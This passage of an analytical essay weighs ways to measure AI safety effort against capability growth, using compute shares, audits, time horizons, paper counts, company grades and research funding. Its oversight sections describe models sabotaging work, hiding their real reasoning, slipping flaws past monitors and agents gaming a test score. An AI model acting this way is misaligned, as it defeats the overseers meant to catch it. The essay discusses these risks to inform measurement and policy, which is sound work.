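| All R&D | $10 billion | 2,000 ($2 billion) | $12 billion |
| Safety | $0.6 billion | 400 ($0.4 billion) | $1 billion |
| Safety share | 6% | 20% | 8.3% |

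The company could truthfully report any of the three percentages. In general, the safety share of spending is

m = kc + (1 − k)h

where c is the safety share of compute, h is the safety share of the payroll, and k is the fraction of the R&D budget that goes to compute. As k rises, m moves towards c. If the company doubled its compute to $20 billion and kept the other shares the same, its safety share of spending would fall from 8.3 to 7.3 percent, although it would be spending more on safety than before.

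*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of AI R&D spending that goes to capital, which is closely related to k, as one sign of how far AI has taken over AI research. The same number would help outsiders interpret a safety share.

A company like this one couldn't meet the one-third target through hiring alone. A third of the budget is $4 billion. Even if all 2,000 researchers worked on safety, they would account for only $2 billion, so safety would still need 20 percent of the compute. With the current 400 safety researchers, it would need 36 percent.

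Headcounts aren't necessarily a fairer measure of safety research than compute shares, because safety's low share of compute may be partly a result of scarcity. Researchers who expect to be refused compute will choose projects that need few chips, and the company can then point out that safety research doesn't need many. Leike's complaint suggests that at least one team wanted considerably more compute than it got.

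One problem with headcounts is that the share of people working on safety depends on whether the total includes all staff or only researchers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total staff at about 5,300 in September 2026, which presumably includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If 300 of them did safety research, that would be under 6 percent of the staff but perhaps 20 percent of the researchers.

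Counts of safety staff also depend on who is included. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the group working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. His estimate is now two years old and covers only those who worked on long-term risks. A count that included staff who filter harmful content or test for ordinary misuse would be much larger.

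The same difficulty affects comparisons of OpenAI with Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek. Unless the count uses the same definition for every company, one with a large content moderation team could seem to do more safety research than one with a small team studying how models deceive their overseers.

Headcounts will also become less informative as AI does more of the research. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, nearly six for every employee. A small safety team with many agents might get more done than a larger one without them.

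### What an auditor would need to check

Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. This is true of the amount of compute a company uses, but its purpose is much harder to check, because a training run for a safety experiment can look just like one for a commercial model.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such an audit. A company would first log all its computing work. For each research job, the log would record the owner, the type of chip and number of chip-hours used, the code and data, and any jobs or agents it started. The company would then convert its different chips into a common unit, estimate how much of its capacity was idle, and sort the rest into capability and other work, partly with AI and partly by hand. It would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks,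 for an outside auditor to verify.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, use a stricter rule for mixed work than Anthropic does. They count any job with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, even if it mainly improves safety, and they prefer to count too much as capability work rather than too little. That makes sense if the aim is to limit capability research, because companies will try to relabel such research. But the rule is too strict for measuring safety effort, because it treats a mainly protective project with a small commercial benefit like an ordinary attempt to build a stronger model. Publishing mixed work as a separate category would serve both purposes.

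Dean and Larsen also propose that companies describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects they have classed as non-capability work, chosen in proportion to the compute each used. If a tenth of the compute classed this way were really used for capability work, the sample would include at least one misclassified project about 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent were, the chance would drop to about 45 percent. The auditor would also have to recognise that the project's description was misleading. Sampling would therefore probably expose large-scale relabelling but could easily miss a few mislabelled projects.

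According to the plan, its basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough for the plan's main example, in which capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute. But if the error means 6 percent of a company's total compute, it would be larger than Anthropic's entire safety share of around 4 percent. An audit that could confirm a major slowdown might therefore be too imprecise to show whether safety research had grown by half.

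An auditor would also have to check that the total is complete, since a company could run capability experiments on machines that its log leaves out. Outside estimates can help. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers the compute used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI, but not by any Chinese developer. Epoch's earlier estimates for Anthropic in 2025 came to $6.8 billion, and a Wall Street Journal report on the draft prospectus, which Mowshowitz quotes, put the true figure at $7.3 billion. An estimate that close could reveal that a quarter of the compute was missing from a log, but not that a twentieth was.

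An auditor would need payroll and project records to check how much money and how many staff a company devotes to safety. Job titles wouldn't be enough, because many researchers divide their time between safety and capabilities.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of what an outside reviewer can currently achieve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to private data, but it studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not how much the company devotes to safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

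Anthropic was also allowed to redact what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. An audit of safety compute might need fewer redactions, because the projects it has to describe publicly are the least useful to rivals.

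Accurate reporting also depends on the consequences for a company that gets its figures wrong. Dean and Larsen propose putting the figures first in the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and later moving them to financial disclosures or another channel with real legal liability. They expect this move would make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully themselves. Anthropic published its 6 percent figure in a blog post, but its compute costs are in a prospectus, where a false statement could lead investors to sue.

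## Measuring progress in capabilities and in safety

Money and compute show how much effort goes into each kind of research, but not how much anyone learns from it. To judge whether safety research is keeping up, people need measures of results. Capabilities have several fairly good ones, but the proposed measures for safety are weaker, and none uses a unit that allows a direct comparison with capabilities.

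### Capability indices

The simplest measure of capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. It stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test whose lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped write a harder replacement called Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 13.4 percent on the new exam when it came out in early 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7 percent. But the scores alone don't show whether that was a bigger advance than going from 60 to 90 percent on MMLU.

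The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks, nearly 40 at its launch. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index relies on item response theory, which comes from educational testing and allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. In the theory's standard form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores one half. Models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the index can continue after the old one saturates.

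Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points is the distance between those two models. In September 2026, Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, and it estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. By mid-November, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores. Epoch also changed its statistical model that month to estimate uncertainty better, so older and newer scores may not match exactly.

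A high ECI doesn't guarantee good work. When Epoch gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from its own office, none met the standard it expects of an employee. The index also combines different skills into one number, which can hide large differences between them. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. In a separate analysis, Epoch found that progress on several capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that models may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

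### Time horizons

METR measures the length of task that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which an AI agent should succeed half the time, where the length is how long a human expert takes. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve that can be written as

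P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the human time, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at tasks that a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR finds that agents do worse on messier work. METR also likens the human times to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project.

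Time horizons have grown much faster than most people would expect of software. In January 2026, METR estimated a horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. In May 2026, it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR also estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates of the doubling time by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are closer to four months.

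METR's measure is reaching its ceiling. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model solves almost every task, too few failures remain to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. If a suite had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, solving one more of them could raise a model's horizon by many hours. Adding longer tasks is expensive because someone has to pay an expert for several days to attempt each one. Re-testing old models is also difficult. When METR (2026) introduced its current suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

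### Measuring progress inside a company

Public measures also lag behind the models companies have internally. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI that includes unreleased models, and METR analysed the scores when it investigated the company in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz quotes the main result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which is that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

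This estimate depends partly on unreleased models. An earlier Anthropic figure, which left out the newest of them, was 1.7. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An outsider relying on public models would have noticed the acceleration later and judged it to be smaller.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed roughly 80 percent of it to the use of AI in research, an estimate it considers very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports reasons to doubt the 1.9 figure. The index favours tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

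Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude does, using Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26 percent of the work was at AL4, the level at which Claude "leads"; more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint reports that the AL4 share was less than 1 percent in February. To calculate these shares, Anthropic grouped its sample of tasks into a tree of 542 nodes. IT之家 reports that 378 of these were categories at the finest level.

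The rise from 1 to 26 percent may overstate the improvement. The index counts tasks above a threshold, so if many were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all past it. Claude also rates the tasks, so part of any later change could come from using a newer Claude as the rater. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor its metrics, which would help with the rater problem but not the threshold problem.

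Employees' own estimates are even less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using its strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing the small sample and the framing of the questions, among other problems. Timing people at work has also become difficult because many developers now run several agents at once, as METR (2026) found in its own studies.

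Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, the company's overall pace could have increased much less. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and didn't speed up the other half, the work as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. OpenAI has since suggested another measure, the perplexity of its base models, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next in a text. Measuring it does not require a supply of test tasks, which can run out. But a base model has not yet been trained to use tools and carry out long jobs, so its perplexity would miss much of what METR's horizons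 measure.

### Counting safety papers

The oldest way to measure safety research is to count publications, but it is hard to decide which ones to include. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found no authoritative journal of AI safety and no single category for it in the main research repositories, so it wrote its own definition. In 2024 Semafor reported that, by that definition, safety accounted for 2 percent of AI research worldwide and 5 percent of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021. In a later ETO count, for 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon University ranked first with 646 safety articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494.

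More recent figures cover ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. Safety's share of their accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3 percent (999 papers) in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. A language model used the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers to sort them into safety, general capabilities, and two neighbouring groups that cover subjects such as truthfulness and fairness. The 2 percent and the 8.3 percent don't form a trend, because they come from different collections of papers and different definitions.

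The growth in the conference figures is large enough to be real, but it's less clear what has grown. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text were. Probably mainstream researchers have taken up the subject, and more of them also now describe ordinary work on reliability as safety. Over the whole period, 657 papers were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and 457 on alignment training, but only nine were on control (trying to prevent harm even if a model is working against its overseers). Much safety research also appears as preprints, reports or blog posts, which a conference count misses.

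Publication shares are still less informative for companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classifies the output of several developers but expresses doubt that the resulting share has much to do with what matters. One reason is that companies choose what to publish. If a company with 50 capability papers and 10 safety papers keeps 40 of the capability papers secret, its published safety share rises from 17 to 50 percent, even though its research hasn't changed.

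As with headcounts, the result depends on how safety research is defined. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) mainly examines how AI behaves after release, while an earlier classification it cites covers only technical safety research done before release.

### Grading companies

Another approach is to have experts grade each company. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has 37 indicators in six areas and uses American college grades. The table shows the overall results and the grades for existential safety, the area most concerned with keeping very powerful systems under control.

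| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

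Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, four received a lower grade this time and one received a higher one. A small difference in score can change the letter grade, though. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so its drop to a C is weak evidence that anything got worse.

The index is useful for comparing how companies behave. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. The Future of Life Institute (2026) also credits OpenAI with the best risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a variety of outside testers.

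But a company's grade depends mostly on its policies and openness, so it could improve its grade by publishing a better policy without discovering anything. If it discovered a reliable way to detect deception in its models and kept it secret, its grade could stay the same.

### Testing oversight directly

The most relevant evidence comes from testing whether people can still oversee a model. Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and a human or another model can check that reasoning for signs of trouble. This protection weakens if a model can do difficult tasks without writing out its reasoning.

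*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models answer questions without chain of thought (CoT), which is written reasoning. It tests models on questions from 43 benchmarks and compares the results with how long people need for the same questions. GPT-5.5 and similar models were 50 percent reliable on questions that take people about three minutes. That length, called the time horizon, has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

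Three minutes is reassuringly short, but a model might still write pages of plausible reasoning that leave out the real reason for its decision. A fuller test would have to check both how much a model can work out in private and how far its written reasoning reflects what it is doing.

Statistics from monitors in use are harder to interpret. Anthropic's monitor blocked around 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and humans see about 50 of them. If the number of blocked actions halved next year, the agents might be behaving better, or the monitor might be missing more.

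To tell these apart, a tester has to plant bad actions. Suppose a monitor catches 180 of 200 planted sabotage attempts by one model and 140 of 200 by its successor. The catch rate has dropped from 90 to 70 percent, so oversight has become worse even though nobody changed the monitor.

Safety has no equivalent of the ECI mainly because a safeguard's performance depends on the model it has to restrain, so last year's result may not hold for this year's model. A coding task, by contrast, stays equally hard whichever model attempts it, so scores from different years can go on one scale. Publication shares and company grades avoid the problem only because they don't test safeguards. The no-CoT horizon uses METR's unit, minutes of human work, but it measures a capability that makes oversight harder, not what safety researchers have achieved.

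### When a safety benchmark measures capability

Combining safety benchmarks into an index, as Epoch did for capabilities, could produce a score that partly measures general capability instead of safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores were closely correlated with capability and with the amount of compute used in training. A company could therefore build a larger model and present its higher safety scores as safety progress, which is the practice the title refers to.

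For example, if a test of truthfulness uses questions about common misconceptions, a model that knows more will get more of them right, even if nobody has made it more honest.

If capability and a safety score have a correlation of 0.9 across models, capability accounts for 81 percent of the variation in the safety score. One could try to subtract the part of a safety gain that usually comes with greater capability. Suppose a safety score usually rises by six points for every ten points of ECI, and a new model is 15 ECI points ahead of its predecessor and scores ten points higher on safety. A 15-point ECI gain usually comes with a nine-point safety gain, so only one point could be due to safety research, and it could easily be noise.

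This adjustment could hide real progress, because the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. In that case, the two scores would rise together even if the safety training caused much of the improvement, and the adjustment would subtract some of its effect. To separate the causes, a developer would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with the safety method and one without.

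*Safetywashing* proposes defining safety research as goals that can be separated empirically from general capability. This is a sensible rule for funders who want to change the pace of safety research relative to capability research, because companies will fund safety work that also improves general capability as part of their ordinary commercial spending. But the rule seems too narrow as a definition of safety. A medical system that makes fewer mistakes because it knows more medicine is still safer for patients.

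The no-CoT results add a safety measure that worsens as models become able to do more without written reasoning. Stronger models have tended to do more without it, so a developer can't improve its result just by training a stronger model. If a new model were much more capable overall but could do no more without written reasoning than earlier models, that would be fairly good evidence of deliberate safety work, or at least of a design that is easier to oversee.

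Measuring spillovers from safety research into capabilities has proved harder than identifying suspicious benchmarks. Most available figures are assumptions, such as the AI Futures Project's guess of 5 percent, and Anthropic hasn't published how much of its compute goes to mixed work. One could estimate the spillover from a method by removing it from a model's training and measuring how far the model's capabilities fall, but this would miss ideas that spread to other projects.

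Sharing safety findings can also help capability researchers. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly for this reason, although co-founder Sam McCandlish also admits that the removed evidence is commercially sensitive, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The risk is plausible, but outsiders can't judge its size without seeing what Anthropic removed.

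### Is hidden reasoning gaining on oversight?

Time horizons with and without written reasoning let us compare two reasonable measures of whether oversight is keeping up. GPT-5's horizon with written reasoning was a little over two hours in 2025, and the best reading in 2026 was about 16 hours, which fits a doubling every four months. The horizon without written reasoning was about three minutes in 2026 and doubles every year. The table rounds these figures and extends both trends to 2027.

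| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027, if trends continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon with written reasoning | 2 hours | 16 hours | 128 hours |
| Horizon without it | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Second as a share of the first | 1.25% | 0.31% | 0.08% |

These numbers are rough, because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks and the 16-hour figure is at the limit of what METR can measure, but the directions are clear enough. Models need to write down their reasoning for a growing share of what they can do, so oversight is improving quickly by that measure. However, the length of the tasks they can do without writing down their reasoning doubles each year, so oversight is getting worse when measured in minutes.

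The share is the better guide if the concern is that a model will carry out a long, complicated project, such as building a weapon, without leaving readable traces. The minutes matter more if a little hidden reasoning is enough to do harm. An agent might spend days openly writing software and need only a few minutes' worth of private reasoning to decide where to put a flaw that reviewers would miss. If that decision took the equivalent of 12 minutes of human thought, models could do it half the time by about 2028.

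The share also has the weakness that *Safetywashing* identified in benchmarks. It falls whenever a company makes its agents better at long tasks, even without any safety research. A company could therefore cite the share to argue that safety was catching up while its critics cited the minutes to argue that it wasn't, and both figures would be accurate.

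## How far new funding changes what researchers do

New funding for safety research matters only if it leads someone to do different work. A grant can instead fund a project that the researcher would have done with another funder's money, or raise the pay of people already in the field. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from biomedicine and defence, where economists have tracked research funding for decades.

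### Who applies

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own topics. It also holds competitions that each offer about $2–3 million for work on a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) compares each competition's subject with the scientists' earlier work to see who enters.

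Most scientists stay close to what they already do. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that a larger budget attracts more applicants but matters much less than how similar a scientist's existing work is to the subject being funded. Being in the top percentile of similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

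If some scientists enter a distant competition only when it offers more money, an economist can estimate how much they need to change direction by a given amount. Myers puts the price of a 30 percent change at roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change it called qualitatively small, one standard deviation, takes an extra $1 million a year. The published paper, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), also concludes that switching is expensive, but adds that targeted money may still be worth it because more productive scientists pursue it.

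Getting researchers to change direction probably costs less in AI safety than in biomedicine. A biomedical grant has to pay for staff and equipment, while a machine learning researcher who moves from ordinary reliability work to interpretability can keep most of their tools. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave out $140 million in 2025. At the biomedical price of $4 million each, that would shift the work of 35 established scientists by 30 percent.

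### After the award

Comparing grant winners with losers is misleading if the winners had better proposals. Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* avoids this problem by using the way the NIH awards grants. One panel scores all the proposals in a scientific area, but the proposals then compete for money within institutes that each cover a group of diseases. Two proposals of equal quality can therefore have different chances of being funded, because one institute has more to spend.

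The winners published more than comparable losers, and their papers were closer to the competition's subject. Both effects faded after four to five years. Funders who want lasting change may have to keep paying for it, or support researchers early enough that the new subject becomes their specialty.

The effect on output can also be small. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied all applications for the NIH's standard research grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication. A plausible explanation is that good applicants who are turned down find money elsewhere, so much of the grant displaces another funder's money. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) note that the effect was larger for younger scientists.

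Freeman and Van Reenen also studied what happens when a whole field's funding rises quickly. The NIH's annual budget grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, then stopped growing. The number of postdocs rose fast, but the number of principal investigators, the scientists who run laboratories, barely changed. American biomedical publications kept growing at about the same rate as before. By 2006 the NIH was making slightly fewer of its main research awards than in 1998, although it received 43 percent more applications. This looks like a poor return, but it doesn't prove that the doubling failed, because nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the extra money.

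Their explanation is that adjustment costs rise faster than the size of the change. Setting up five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. A field that grows too fast also trains too many people. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, loses 5 percent of them every year and is meant to grow to 2,000. To get there in two years, it has to take in 550 newcomers in the first year and 575 in the second, but after that it needs only 100 a year. If it takes ten years instead, the intake never goes above 200.

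AI safety may be repeating part of this. Fellowships such as MATS and Pivotal bring newcomers into the field, which fits Myers's results, since people who haven't specialised yet should be cheaper to attract. But an essay in The Counterfactual, a blog that advocates far more spending on AI politics, criticises the fellowships for employing mentors and research managers but nobody to find jobs for their graduates, some of whom go from one fellowship to the next. Until recently, there was also no training for the operations managers and recruiters that new organisations need.

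Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, argued that the US government subsidised companies' demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them. A safety funder could make the same mistake by paying for jobs that nobody can fill, or the opposite one by paying for training that doesn't lead to a job.

### When the money goes into pay

Most research spending pays salaries, and higher pay can't produce many new physicists within a year. Using US wage survey data, Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, showed that government research spending significantly raises scientists' pay, especially in defence-related jobs such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary on his work, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little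 to do with defence, didn't get the same rise, which makes a general boom in engineering an unlikely explanation. Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

A simple model shows how this works. Let e be the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1 percent. If the whole budget goes on pay, the fraction of a small budget increase that buys more researchers is

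e / (1 + e)

and the rest raises pay. If e is one half, a third of the money buys more research. Doubling the budget would then raise pay by 59 percent and the number of researchers by only 26 percent.

In Goolsbee's account, higher pay also reduces private research, because companies that get no government money still have to pay more for their scientists. Governments usually see this as a drawback, but it could help a funder who wants to change the relative pace of safety and capability research, if the companies respond by hiring fewer capability researchers.

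Safety funders are probably too small to have much of this effect, and the pressure mostly comes from capability companies. According to The Counterfactual, most senior researchers at these companies earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, and a few offers have reached $250 million. The essay proposes matching the ordinary salaries to bring such people into safety research. This could work, but it could be expensive. If safety organisations with 1,000 employees earning $300,000 each hired 200 more people from AI companies at $1 million, and had to raise everybody else to the same salary, they would spend an extra $900 million a year, including $700 million on people who were already doing safety research.

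### Competing with the market

Salaries are high at AI companies because capability research is profitable. The economist Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change explains how profit affects the direction of research. Inventors choose between technologies by comparing what each is likely to earn. In a simplified form, with S for safety and C for capabilities,

V_S / V_C = (p_S / p_C) × (M_S / M_C)

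where V is the value of an innovation, p is the price that users will pay for it, and M is the size of its market. A grant can make up for a small market, but the amount it has to cover grows with the larger one.

Suppose a team expects to earn $10 million from a capability project and $2 million from a safety project. An $8 million grant for the safety project makes the two equally attractive. If growth in the AI market triples the earnings from both projects, the grant has to be $24 million to keep them equally attractive. A safety fund that gives the same amount every year will therefore lose influence as the industry grows.

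The theory is about profit, but many safety researchers have other motives. Some accept lower pay because they think the work is urgent, so a grant doesn't have to make up the whole difference. Customers also pay for some safety work, such as making models follow instructions, so grants should have more effect if they fund work that customers don't value.

Temporary funding can have permanent effects. In a 2012 paper on energy, Acemoglu and three co-authors showed that a temporary subsidy can permanently shift research toward clean technology if it builds up enough knowledge to make clean research the more profitable choice. Something similar may have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF, and it later became a standard way to make commercial chatbots. By one keyword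 count, papers on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. RLHF no longer needs safety grants, but it has also contributed a great deal to AI capabilities.

### Do money and attention move together?

The RLHF count comes from a 2026 dataset on the history of AI safety. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including 79 grants worth $764 million, and includes keyword counts of papers for 23 research directions. Its compiler concludes that funding and research "almost never arrive together". The most striking example is interpretability, which reportedly has 37 times as many papers as expected from its grants.

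That number is much less reliable than it looks. The compiler divided the number of interpretability papers by the number expected if every direction produced papers at the field's average rate per dollar. But the dataset has only about $1 million in grants labelled as interpretability. It leaves out what AI companies pay their own interpretability teams, and it puts venture capital in a separate category. Including the $50 million that Goodfire raised would alone eliminate the gap.

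The dates are also unreliable. The dataset has no itemised grants for evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave) before 2024, and then about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. More than half of that is the budgets of Canada's and Australia's safety institutes, which cover five and four years respectively. The dataset records each budget under a single year, so the money seems to arrive all at once, well before anyone has spent it. The paper counts also depend heavily on the choice of keywords. When the compiler removed the standalone term "interpretability" from one search, the count fell severalfold.

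Even if the mismatch in timing is real, it doesn't show that funding has no effect, because a grant that trains somebody in 2021 might not lead to papers until 2024. Testing for an effect would require comparing similar research directions that did and didn't get money, as Myers did with similar applicants.

In the same dataset, the number of safety papers, counting each paper once, rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. Over much of that time, Open Philanthropy was giving less to technical safety. It gave $81.7 million in 2021 and between $28 million and $50 million in 2024, depending on how one counts. Earlier grants may have helped, but much of the growth must have other causes, such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which gave thousands of researchers a new system to study. This explanation also fits the finding that few recent safety papers at leading conferences have a link to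 a known safety organisation or funder.

Funders seem to have more influence over small, new research directions. Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy over its first three years and had a formal research agenda on control by 2023. The first grants came before both the research and the agenda, so the funder may have chosen the people and left them to find the subject.

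Grants labeled as safety funding may not pay for safety research. Of the $43.2 million that Open Philanthropy recorded for technical safety in 2017, $30 million was general support for OpenAI. General support can give a funder influence over a company, but it doesn't restrict the money to any particular kind of research.

### Can the field use billions?

A research field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money it can use well at a given time. The Counterfactual claims that AI safety can't absorb billions of dollars, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. The essay proposes spending most of the money on media and politics while building up the research field.

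The shortage includes grantmakers. The whole field has 30 to 60 of them, according to the essay. Coefficient's technical team had only three investigators when it gave out its $140 million, or about $47 million each. At that rate, Coefficient would need about 21 investigators to give away the $1 billion it expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

But the essay also quotes Julian Hazell, a grantmaker on the team, who says the team roughly tripled its staff and its grants in a year without any clear fall in impact per dollar. He is judging his own team's work, so this is modest evidence. Still, if the field had been close to the limit of how much money it could use, the additional grants should have looked noticeably worse. The claim that research can't absorb billions is plausible for a single year, but much less so over five or ten.

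The other reply is that money can buy compute and AI agents when researchers are scarce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising research directions than people to work on them. They hope to give agents the well-defined problems so that people can spend their time on vaguer and riskier ones.

### What the automated researchers achieved

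Wen and colleagues ran the April 2026 experiment in which nine agents far outscored two human researchers. The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.6, had to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. This is a stand-in for people supervising an AI that is more capable than they are. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result with weak supervision − weak model's result) / (result with correct answers − weak model's result)

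If the weak model gets 60 percent of the answers right and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct answers, the humans' PGR of 0.23 corresponds to a strong model that gets 64.6 percent right. The agents' PGR of 0.97 corresponds to 79.4 percent.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The two researchers spent their week tuning four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which made it easier to find a method that happened to suit the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the problem the company chose is unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective score.

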